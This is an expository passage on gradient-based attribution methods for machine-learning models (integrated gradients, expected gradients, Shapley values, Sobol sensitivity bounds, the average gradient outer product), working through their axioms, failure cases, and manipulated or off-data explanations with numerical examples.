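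Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider these axioms too restrictive. They prove that any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2, where L measures that stability, d is the number of inputs and M is the greatest curvature of the function. They suggest that the known problems with multiplying the gradient by the input may affect all such methods.

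The bound is too loose to establish this for photographs because it grows with the number of inputs. An image with 150,000 pixel values could have a very large remainder. The running example's function isn't smooth enough for the theorem, but it shows how much the methods can differ. At x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient times the difference from the baseline is 0, while IG is 1.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose an alternative that keeps linearity but drops completeness and dummy. One version scores the first of two inputs by fixing its value and averaging the output over all values of the other. If the model's output is x₂, and both inputs range from 0 to 1, x₁ gets a score of 0.5 even though it doesn't affect the output. The dummy axiom rules out this kind of result, which is a good reason to keep it.

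### Changing a feature's units

Suppose a model's forecast of electricity demand rises by 2 megawatts per degree Fahrenheit. In Celsius, the slope is 3.6 megawatts per degree, because a Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large. The average gradient therefore depends on the unit of temperature.

The IG score doesn't change as long as the baseline is the same temperature in both scales. For an input of 86°F (30°C) and a baseline of 68°F (20°C), the score is 18 × 2 = 36 megawatts in Fahrenheit and 10 × 3.6 = 36 megawatts in Celsius. But if the baseline is zero in each scale, the scores are 172 and 108 megawatts, because 0°F and 0°C are different temperatures.

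Changing units can also reverse a ranking. If demand rises by 3 megawatts per percentage point of humidity, humidity has a higher average gradient than temperature in Fahrenheit but a lower one in Celsius. Each average gradient correctly gives the effect of a step in the chosen unit, so ranking features this way requires comparable steps. Pixels already share a unit. For other data, one can divide each feature by its standard deviation, though the ranking then also depends on how much each feature varies in the data.

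### Why IG breaks distributional marginality

Suppose all the data lie between 1 and 2, where the running function is flat. A constant function has the same slope there, so distributional marginality requires the two functions to have equal scores. But at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, IG gives the running function a score of 1 and the constant function 0. The difference comes entirely from the part of the path below 1, where there are no data.

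EG breaks the axiom too, even though its baselines are real examples. Suppose the data form two clusters, and one function is constant while another is flat within each cluster but rises in the gap between them. The two functions have the same gradient at every data point, but EG gives them different scores because its paths between clusters cross the gap.

Leino and colleagues want the axiom because a network's behaviour away from the data is unpredictable. But breaking it has the benefit of letting IG give credit to an input whose slope is zero throughout the data. IG does satisfy the original marginality principle, which requires scores to match if the slopes match everywhere.

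### The dispute over completeness

Completeness conflicts with linear agreement, so requiring completeness of every score rules out distributional influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues make completeness central to their argument for conductance, their extension of IG to hidden units, because it ensures that no evidence for or against the prediction gets lost between layers.

They also use examples to show how incomplete scores can mislead. Besides the wrong-sign example that they use against influence, they describe a unit whose activation y passes through ReLU(y − 1), which they use against gradient × activation. If y rises from 0 to 1.1, the output rises by only 0.1, but gradient × activation gives the unit 1.1. (They place the activation just below 1, where the gradient is zero and the problem disappears.)

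Leino and colleagues reply that completeness isn't universal even in game theory. The Banzhaf index, which measures how often a voter can change a result, lacks it. In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member's vote matters when the other two disagree. If everyone votes independently and at random, this happens half the time, so each member scores 0.5 and the scores add up to 1.5. The Shapley value gives each member one-third, for a total of 1. Leino and colleagues cite a proof by Straffin that the choice between a complete and an incomplete index depends on how independent the inputs are.

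This is a convincing reply to the idea that every useful score must be complete. A committee member who wants to know how often a vote will matter needs the answer 0.5. But some users need to divide a total among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit histories, where the number the model outputs matters, not just the top-ranked class. Leino and colleagues accept that influence and attribution may have complementary uses.

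### Completeness and weak dependence on the input

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove that the simple conversion from influence to attribution in a linear model has no counterpart for piecewise-linear models in general.

Weak dependence requires the scores within each linear region of a ReLU network to depend only on the weights and constant term of that region's linear function, so every input in the region gets the same scores. The plain gradient satisfies this.

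Srinivas and Fleuret also use a much looser definition of completeness. It requires only that some fixed formula recover the output from the scores and the input, so the scores don't have to add up to any particular value. If there is a baseline, the formula must recover the difference in output between the input and the baseline, and it may also use the baseline and the scores there.

Their proof counts numbers. With D inputs, the linear function in a region has D weights and a constant term, making D + 1 numbers, but an explanation has only D scores. Different linear functions must therefore share the same scores. Since the scores stay the same throughout the region, the formula would give both functions the same outputs, although their outputs differ. A similar argument covers explanations with a baseline. (The counting step needs scores that vary continuously with the model. Otherwise,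 a contrived score could store two numbers in the digits of one.)

The running function levels off at 1, while 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − x) levels off at 1.5. Both have a slope of 1 at x = 0 and a slope of 0 at x = 2, but between these points the running function rises by 1 and the other by 1.5. So no formula could recover the rise from the slopes at the two ends.

The conflict disappears when the model is fully linear, when the baseline is in the same region as the input, or when the model is a ReLU network without constant terms. The output of such a ReLU network equals the sum of each input times its slope.

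Because IG is complete, it cannot satisfy weak dependence. Yang and colleagues argued for nearby baselines using the two-region function from Srinivas and Fleuret, who chose it to illustrate this conflict. They find IG's changing ranking of the inputs counterintuitive, but it is correct for an attribution.

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution, full-gradients, scores the network's biases (its constant terms) as well as its inputs. Each input or bias gets a score equal to its value times the slope of the output with respect to it. For a ReLU network, these scores add up exactly to the output and satisfy weak dependence.

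For the running function at x = 2, full-gradients give all the credit to the 1 outside the ReLU and none to x or the 1 inside the ReLU. They therefore give the same answer as the saliency map about which inputs mattered. Full-gradients also break implementation invariance, because writing the same function as x − ReLU(x − 1) moves the credit to the constant inside the ReLU.

### Axioms by method

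The table covers the signed versions of the methods. Taking absolute values breaks linear agreement and linearity. For distributional marginality, the data are real examples and the saliency map uses one of them. For EG, the table uses the versions of the axioms that apply to a distribution of baselines.

| Axiom | Saliency map | SmoothGrad | Distributional influence | IG | EG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
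| Linear agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Distributional marginality | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Distribution linearity | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable | Yes, for the baselines |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity | No | No | Only for special distributions, such as the line from baseline to input | Yes | Yes |
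| Completeness | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes, if swapping the inputs leaves the distribution unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Affine scale invariance | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weak dependence | Yes | No | Not applicable | No | No |

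## When does an average over the data hide an input that matters?

An input can have an average gradient of zero even when the output depends entirely on it. This can happen because positive and negative slopes cancel, or because all the data lie on plateaus, where the output is flat. Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents cancellation but doesn't help with plateaus.

### Slopes that cancel

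For f(x) = x², with x uniform on −1 to 1, the slope is 2x. The negative and positive slopes cancel, so the average gradient is 0, even though x is the only input. For f = x₁x₂, the slope for each input is the value of the other one, so if both inputs have mean zero, both average gradients are 0.

For x², the correct answer to Stoker's question about shifting a whole population is zero. If every x rises by the same tiny amount, the average of x² stays the same, because the decreases where x is negative offset the increases where x is positive. But this doesn't mean that x has no effect on the model's output.

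Gradients are prone to cancel when averaged over photographs. In the earlier example of a ball, the sign of the slope depended on whether the ball was darker or lighter than its background, so averaging over both kinds of photograph could give the ball's pixels scores near zero, even if the classifier relies on them in every photograph. Scores for the internal parts of language models can also cancel when averaged.

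### Morris's measures and the mean squared slope

Engineers encountered cancellation when screening large simulations for inputs they could safely ignore. The Morris method, from 1991, raises one input by a fixed step from many random starting points and divides each change in output by the step. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes the two numbers Morris computed from these ratios, their mean μ and standard deviation σ. A high σ means that the input's effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs.

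With very small steps, the ratios become slopes. For x², μ is 0 and σ is about 1.15, so looking at both shows that x matters. Campolongo and colleagues later added the mean absolute value, μ*, which is 1 for x². Sudret and Mai (2014), in *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions*, give cancellation as the reason for the change.

Another option is the mean squared slope, which engineers call a derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM):

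νᵢ = average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = μᵢ² + σᵢ²

For x², with x uniform on −1 to 1, the average squared slope ν is 4/3, all of which comes from variation in the slopes because their average is zero. For the product x₁x₂, with both inputs uniform on the same range, ν is 1/3 for each input. For a neural network, ν takes no more computation than the average gradient, since both use the same slopes.

### The bound on the total Sobol index

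A mean squared slope is hard to interpret by itself. Engineers often prefer the total Sobol index, which is the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, alone or in combination with others. One way to define it is to replace xᵢ with a fresh random draw, leave the other inputs as they are, and see how much the output changes:

Sᵢ = average of (f(x) − f(x with xᵢ redrawn))² / (2V)

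V is the variance of the output. The 2 is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance. For x₁x₂ the index is 1 for both inputs, because fixing either of them at its mean of zero would remove all the variation. The indices can therefore add up to more than 1.

Estimating the index directly can take a very large number of model runs. For independent inputs, with xᵢ uniform on a to b, the mean squared slope gives an upper bound:

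Sᵢ ≤ ((b − a)²/π²) × νᵢ/V

The bound follows from the Poincaré inequality. With every input except xᵢ held fixed, the output is a function of one variable, so its variance is at most a constant times its mean squared slope. For a variable uniform on [a, b], the constant is (b − a)²/π². Averaging over the other inputs and dividing by V gives the bound.

An engineer can then ignore any input whose bound is small. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) suggests a threshold of about 5%.

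The bound for each input of x₁x₂ is 1.22. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) shows that the bound is always about 1.22 times the true index when the function is linear in that input. For x² the bound is 6.1, which is too large to be a useful estimate of x's share of the variance, but no one who saw it would ignore x.

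Kucherenko and Song also give a tighter bound, which puts less weight on slopes near the ends of the interval. This bound is exactly 1 for the product and 3 for x². *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves similar bounds for other weights and distributions.

For an input that follows a Gaussian distribution with variance s², the average gradient μ gives a lower bound on the same index:

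s²μᵢ²/V ≤ Sᵢ ≤ s²νᵢ/V

With independent Gaussian inputs, a large average gradient proves that an input matters, but an input with an average gradient of zero may still matter. The gap between the bounds is s²σᵢ²/V, which is small when the slope varies little.

### When squaring exaggerates

A small ν is good evidence that an input doesn't matter, at least when the data have no large gaps. A large ν is much weaker evidence that it does. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, use a function with a tiny, fast ripple. One version of it is

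f = 0.1 × cos(100x₁) + x₂

Suppose both inputs are uniform on −π to π. Changing x₁ never moves the output by more than 0.2, and its total Sobol index is about 0.0015. But the ripple is so steep that ν is 50 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The average gradients, 0 and 1, rank the inputs correctly because the cancellation here removes a negligible effect. A network's slopes can also fluctuate over tiny distances, which motivated SmoothGrad, so a high ν for a pixel may reflect noise in the gradient.

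Rankings can also go wrong when the function has no ripple. In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) tested the bound on a standard function of 20 inputs with several different distributions. Inputs x₁₁ to x₁₄, which hardly matter, had bounds of 0.014 or less. But x₃ had a much larger bound than x₉ (7.98 versus 0.23) despite having a lower index (0.165 versus 0.192). The bound worked well for finding inputs to ignore but badly for ranking the rest.

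### The average gradient outer product

Neither the mean squared slope nor μ* describes how inputs act together. The average gradient outer product does, by collecting the products of slopes in a matrix:

Aᵢⱼ = average of (∂f/∂xᵢ × ∂f/∂xⱼ)

The diagonal entries of A are the mean squared slopes for each input. Each of the other entries is positive if its two inputs tend to push the output in the same direction, and negative if they tend to push it in opposite directions. For any direction z of length 1, zᵀAz is the mean squared slope when the inputs move together along z. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction with the largest mean squared slope.

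When x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform on −1 to 1, (x₁ + x₂)² and √2 × (x₁² + x₂²) both have a mean squared slope of 8/3 for each input. But the off-diagonal entry of the matrix of averaged gradient products is 8/3 for (x₁ + x₂)² and 0 for the other function. One can tell from the matrix that raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves (x₁ + x₂)² unchanged.

The matrix doesn't show whether the output rises or falls along an eigenvector, because the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. It also doesn't show whether inputs interact, since x₁x₂ and (x₁² + x₂²)/2 have the same matrix even though the inputs interact only in the product.

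Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that training makes WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, proportional to the average gradient outer product for that layer's inputs. Across 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For the first layer of networks trained on four CelebA tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, it was at least 0.97.

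They also used the matrix to find shortcuts. In one experiment, they added a small star to the corner of each training picture, gold for trucks and black for planes, and the matrix showed that the network relied on the star.

A more surprising case was a network that detected lipstick in CelebA portraits with 90.8% accuracy. The diagonal of the matrix was largest around the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. This is strong evidence that the network uses the pixels where the diagonal is large, especially since few people would have guessed them. A pixel-by-pixel average works for these portraits because the faces are in similar positions.

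The link to the weights is less reliable. Tansley and colleagues prove a version of it for networks without nonlinear units, but give a counterexample with two ReLUs. For f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), WᵀW has zeros off the diagonal, while the average gradient outer product has positive entries there because both ReLUs are active for a quarter of the data. It is therefore safer to compute this matrix from gradients than to infer it from the weights.

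Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the matrix in a kernel machine, a simpler type of model, by alternately training the model and reweighting its inputs with the matrix. Average accuracy on the 121 tasks was 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same kind of model without reweighting. However, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods must fit a predictor before computing its gradients. With too little data, the predictor may not learn the directions that matter, and then its gradients won't reveal them. This is a problem for discovering structure in data, but not for explaining an already trained model.

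### Data on plateaus

Now take a logistic function that rises steeply at zero:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20x))

Suppose half the data are at x = −1 and half at x = 1. The output is almost exactly 0 at −1 and almost exactly 1 at 1, so x determines it completely. But the slope at both points is about 0.00000004. The output is saturated at every data point, so the average slope is just as small.

| Function and input | Data | Mean slope | Mean absolute slope | Mean squared slope | Total Sobol index |
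|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Uniform on −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| x₁x₂, score for x₁ | Both uniform on −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.1 × cos(100x₁) + x₂, score for x₁ | Both uniform on −π to π | 0 | 6.4 | 50 | 0.0015 |
| Logistic function of 20x | Half at −1, half at 1 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | 1 |

The last row has no large slopes to cancel, so taking absolute values or squares doesn't help. The average gradient outer product fails for the same reason.

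Integrated gradients (IG) from −1 to 1 give about 1, because the path crosses the steep part. Expected gradients (EG) at x = 1 give about 0.5, because half the baselines are at −1, which gives an IG of about 1, and half are at 1, which gives an IG of 0.

Sometimes a different quantity of interest solves the problem. The log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), equal 20x, which has a slope of 20 everywhere. If a classifier's probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, it makes sense to average the gradient of the score that the network converts to a probability, instead of the gradient of the probability. This only removes plateaus that the conversion creates, because ReLUs inside a network can make the score itself flat.

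### Why the Sobol bound weakens

Tiny slopes alone don't guarantee that an input is unimportant, because the constant in the bound depends on how the data are distributed. In the logistic example, the data have a gap in the middle, and using the constant for uniform data on −1 to 1 would wrongly give a bound of practically 0 for an input whose index is 1.

Roustant and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which the data are uniform on two separate intervals, 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. A function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, and rise only in the gap between them, where there is no data. Its variance over the data is 0.25, but its mean squared slope is 0. The Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance by a constant times the mean squared slope, therefore fails for every constant.

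A few data points in the gap restore the bound but leave it weak. Suppose 1% of the data are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the rest are split equally between the two outer intervals. A function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across the gap and is flat elsewhere has a variance of about 0.25 and a mean squared slope of 0.01. The constant must therefore be at least about 25, compared with 0.91 for data uniform on 0 to 3. Proving that an input accounts for less than 5% of the variance would then require a mean squared slope at least 27 times smaller than with uniform data.

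Lamboni and colleagues give a general formula for a valid constant:

C = 4 × (largest value of min(F, 1 − F)/ρ)²

Here ρ is the density of the data at a point and F is the share of the data below it. At the median, F is 0.5, so C is at least 1/ρ². If the median lies between two clusters and the density there falls to a tenth of its value, this lower limit becomes 100 times larger.

The bound also requires independent inputs. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, as are a patient's height and weight, so for most real datasets the bound is only a rough guide.

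### Averaging within subgroups

Averaging within subgroups can reveal slopes that cancel in the overall average. For x², averaging separately over negative and positive x gives slopes of −1 and 1. For x₁x₂, splitting the data by x₁ doesn't help, because the slope for x₁ is x₂, which still averages to 0 in each half. Splitting by x₂ gives −0.5 and 0.5. The feature to split on is the one that changes the sign of the slope, which may not be the one whose effect is being measured.

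To find groups with similar effects, Scholbeck and colleagues use a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the data by the value of one feature.

*Effector* (2024), which describes a software package, applies a similar idea to a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The curves showing how each prediction changes with the hour of the day typically differed from their average by 96 rentals. Splitting the data into working and non-working days, then splitting working days by year and non-working days by temperature, reduced this difference to 55.

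*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) computes this kind of spread by taking the variance of the effects at each value of a feature, averaging over the values and taking the square root. It's good to report the spread with the average. In the bicycle example, the remaining spread of 55 rentals means that even the subgroup averages hide large differences. A search over many splits can also find groups that differ only by chance, so it's sensible to check the groups on new data.

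Averaging gradients within subgroups doesn't reveal an input's effect when the data lie on plateaus. In the logistic example, the natural groups are the points at −1 and the points at 1, and the average slope is near zero in both. The effect appears only when one compares the two groups' outputs.

Longer steps can allow this comparison. A step of 2 from x = −1 ends at 1 and changes the output by 1, but the same step from x = 1 ends at 3, where there are no data. Scholbeck and colleagues show the problem with leaving the data using a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, trained on x from −5 to 5. Its step effects became irregular as soon as steps ended past x = 5. They recommend shortening such steps. They also mention one standard deviation as a possible step size, but in the logistic example that is 1, which moves x = −1 to 0, the middle of the empty gap.

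### Choosing a distribution that includes the effect

Two quick checks can help detect an input that matters despite its low average. If the mean squared slope is much larger than the square of the mean, the slopes vary a lot and may be cancelling. If the output varies widely across the data while the slopes for every input are close to zero, the data are probably on plateaus. For example, slopes of 0.00000004 are too small to account for the logistic output's standard deviation of 0.5.

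With many inputs, the second check doesn't identify which one is responsible. Redrawing one input at a time, as in the definition of the Sobol index, can identify it without gradients, though this takes a lot of computation for an image with thousands of pixels.

The distribution of interest can then include the region where the output changes:

| Distribution for the logistic function | Average gradient | Question it suits |
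|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at 1 | About 0 | What would a small change do to the existing cases? |
| Uniform on −1 to 1 | 0.5 | How fast does the output rise, on average, between the groups? |
| The single point 0 | 5 | What would tip a borderline case? |

All three averages are correct, but they differ so much that people should choose one based on the question they want to answer, before anyone sees the scores. For example, a hospital that wants to know which measurements decide whether a patient gets treatment could average over patients whose predicted risk is close to the treatment threshold. If there are enough of these patients, the hospital can compute the gradients on real data alone.

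An attribution, such as EG with inputs from one group and baselines from the other, is better for explaining why two groups get different predictions. In the logistic example, EG gives x a score of about 1, but that score depends entirely on the model's slopes between the groups, where there are no data.

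## When do gradients reflect behaviour that the data never test?

A gradient computed at a real example can still depend on the model's behaviour outside the data. Each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, which may never happen in real data. For instance, a patient's weight can't rise while height and body mass index both stay the same.

### Two inputs that are always equal

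Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two thermometers that hang side by side and always agree. These three models then have the same output on every real input:

| Model | Gradient at every point | IG from (0, 0) to (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| x₁ + 1000(x₁ − x₂) | (1001, −1000) | (2002, −2000) |

The average gradient has the same problem as the saliency map, because the slopes are the same at every point. Integrated gradients (IG) and expected gradients (EG) between real inputs have this problem too, even though every point on their paths here is a possible pair of readings. Completeness fixes only the total, which is 2 for all three models. Distributional marginality doesn't help either, because it restricts where a method may use the gradient but not the directions in which the gradient measures change.

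The data do determine the sum of the two slopes. If both readings rise by 0.1, every model's output rises by 0.1, so the slopes must add up to 1. The split between the inputs depends on what the model does when the thermometers disagree, which never happens in the data.

Each gradient still describes its own model correctly. If the first thermometer broke and read one degree too high, the three outputs would be wrong by 1, 0 and 1,001. An engineer would want to know that before installing the third model. But the third model's gradient poorly describes how it handles the readings it actually receives.

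### Gradients left over from initialization

Chance may determine how training divides the weight between two inputs. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ learns to predict the temperature from two thermometers whose readings are always equal in the data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so both weights change by the same amount and their difference keeps its random starting value. Weights that start at (0.3, −0.5) end at (0.9, 0.1), while weights that start at (−0.2, 0.4) end at (0.2, 0.8). Both models predict perfectly, but their weights put the thermometers in opposite orders of importance.

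In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much chance affects the maps of image networks. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on ten ImageNet classes, with different random starting weights. Every copy had an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation between copies. A ratio below 1 means the variation is larger than the part the copies share.

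| Method | Ten ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| IG | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Some of this variation may be faithful, because the copies are different functions and their maps should differ. The copies may also disagree about some photographs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the directions that the data don't constrain. The result is still a strong reason for caution when a pathologist studies one tumour classifier to learn about tumours.

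Averaging the maps of many copies removes most of the variation. By the square-root rule for averages, 30 copies reduce it by a factor of about 5.5 and 50 copies by about 7. In the thermometer example, averaging over starting weights that favour neither input gives (0.5, 0.5). This method requires 30 to 50 training runs, and the result describes what such networks have in common, so a hospital can't use it to learn how the one network it bought behaves.

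### Manipulated explanations

A developer can also choose the free directions on purpose. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds this term to the score:

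1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, so the model seems to depend almost entirely on income and taxes.

An auditor who knew how taxes depend on income could correct for the manipulation by changing both together. When income rises by 1 and taxes by 0.4, the score rises by 400.1 − 400 = 0.1, as before. But for photographs, nobody can write down how thousands of pixels depend on each other.

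Anders and colleagues prove that the trick works in general. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, inside a space with D inputs. The outputs on the data then fix the slopes in only d directions and leave the other D − d free. For any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data but has a gradient map close to the target. The mean squared error between the two maps is at most d/D if all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For images with 1,024 pixels that vary in only 10 ways, this bound is about 0.01.

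The theorem covers the gradient and the gradient times the input, but not integrated gradients (IG). The evidence for IG comes from experiments in which image networks were retrained to produce maps in the shape of the number 42. Retraining to manipulate IG lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 94.72% to 94.65% on a dataset of small clothing images. Averaging gradients over the data does not protect against this manipulation, because such a model can have altered gradients at every example.

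One can also alter the photograph instead of the model. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to ImageNet photographs so that VGG16's map for one photograph, such as a dog, resembled its map for another, such as a cat. The attack worked on both the gradient and IG without changing the predicted class.

They attribute this to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share the same output, and where that surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. Smoothing makes the attack much harder, whether by using SmoothGrad, which takes about 10 to 50 passes, or by replacing the network's ReLUs with smooth curves while computing the map, which takes only one. An average gradient is also hard to attack in this way, since altering one photograph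 in 1,000 moves the average by only a thousandth of the change in that photograph's gradient.

### Class scores with a shared part

Even checking a classifier's probabilities on every possible input may not determine the gradients of its class scores. Most classifiers convert these scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that depends only on the differences between scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every class score therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but can change the gradient of each score.

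If two classes have scores of x₁ and −x₁, adding 5x₂ to both changes the gradient of the first score from (1, 0) to (1, 5), although x₂ has no effect on the probabilities. The difference between the two scores, which is the log-odds when there are two classes, has a gradient of (2, 0) in both cases. A comparative quantity of interest therefore avoids this problem.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using gradients of single class scores at all, and ask why these gradients usually look sensible. Up to a constant, a class score can serve as the logarithm of a density that describes what images of the class look like. The score's gradient then points towards more typical images of that class. They trained one network to bring this implied density closer to the real data, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 78.0% to 72.2%. This network's gradients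 were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying the pixels that the ordinary network could do without. Much of an ordinary score gradient may therefore have little to do with how the network tells classes apart.

### Points between real examples

IG and EG have an additional weakness, because their paths can leave the data even when both ends are real. Many models receive the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 23:59 is close to midnight. Every real input then satisfies x₁² + x₂² = 1. Compare these two models:

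- f = x₁
- g = x₁ + 3(x₁² + x₂² − 1)²

The extra term in g and its slopes are zero everywhere on the circle, so the two models have the same outputs, saliency maps and average gradients for real times.

The straight line from midnight, at (1, 0), to 6 a.m., at (0, 1), passes inside the circle. Its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), doesn't represent any time of day. Along this line, IG gives scores of (−1, 0) for f and (1, −2) for g. Both pairs add up to −1, as completeness requires, but the first score is negative for f and positive for g.

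A path around the edge of the circle would give (−1, 0) for both models. For photographs, one would have to learn such a path. Sarpong and Commey mention methods that take it from a generative model, which produces realistic images and so keeps the points close to the data. These methods don't solve the thermometer problem, because the path there was already on the data and the directions caused the problem.

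### Suppressor variables

A gradient can also mislead when the data determine it completely. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a classifier that must recover a class z, either 1 or −1, from two measurements. The first is the class plus noise, and the second is the noise alone:

| Class z | Noise | x₁ = z + noise | x₂ = noise | x₁ − x₂ |
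|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

x₂ alone carries no information about the class, since it takes the same values in both classes. But the second and third rows have the same x₁, so x₂ is needed to tell them apart. The model x₁ − x₂ is always right, and its gradient of (1, −1) makes the two inputs look equally important. A variable like x₂, which is unrelated to the target but helps remove noise from another input, is called a suppressor.

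In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects blood pressure for age. A doctor who sees a high score for age might then reject a sound model or conclude that older people are more at risk. A high score for a protected attribute such as gender could also mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other inputs.

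They therefore want an input to get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) sets the same requirement. The gradient, IG and Shapley values all do not meet it.

The covariance between each input and the model's output passes in this example, since it is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For Gaussian data, multiplying these covariances by Σ⁻¹ gives the average gradient, and this multiplication is what holds the other inputs fixed. The covariances depend only on the model's outputs for real inputs, so they are the same for all three thermometer models.

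The demand is reasonable for someone studying the disease, but it's a bad guide to what the model uses. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, dropping x₂ because of its zero covariance would raise the error rate from 0 to 16%, even with the best classifier that sees only x₁.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examine this choice for Shapley values, which require an output when only some inputs are available. The interventional version fills in the missing inputs without regard to the available ones, while the conditional version uses values that tend to occur alongside the available ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the inputs are independent.

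In the thermometer example, suppose the average reading is 0 and both thermometers read 2. The interventional Shapley values for the three models are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2002, −2000). These equal the EG values, as they do for any linear model. The conditional values are (1, 1) for all three models, because each reading determines the other. They are true to the data, but they break the dummy axiom by giving x₂ half the credit in a model that ignores it.

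Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. In one experiment, they ranked the features of loan applicants and replaced the highest-ranked ones with average values. The model's predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking. This test is appropriate for finding out what changes the model's output, but it favours the interventional version because it changes features without changing others that depend on them. For example, a real applicant who earned more would also pay more tax.

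The other experiment used a Lasso to predict a simulated drug response from the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The response depended on 40 of those genes. A Lasso is a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a related group and ignore the rest. The conditional version found more of the 40 genes because it shared credit among the genes in each group.

It also took six hours on a laptop for a linear model. Fitting an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over related genes, and using interventional values gave similar results in seconds. This is clearly the better option for a researcher who can choose the model, but an auditor has to explain the existing one.

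Conditional values don't solve the suppressor problem either. In the second row of the suppressor table, with the same Gaussian noise as before, they are 0.27 for x₁ and 0.73 for x₂. This split seems to describe the prediction fairly, since x₁ alone pointed to the wrong class. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

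### Keeping only the directions along the data

Another remedy, used by Anders and colleagues, is to discard the part of the gradient that points away from the data by projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary near the input. In the thermometer example, the projected gradient is (0.5, 0.5) for all three models. For the bank, it is 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes, both before and after the manipulation. To summarise a dataset, one would project each gradient before averaging, because the directions can differ between examples.

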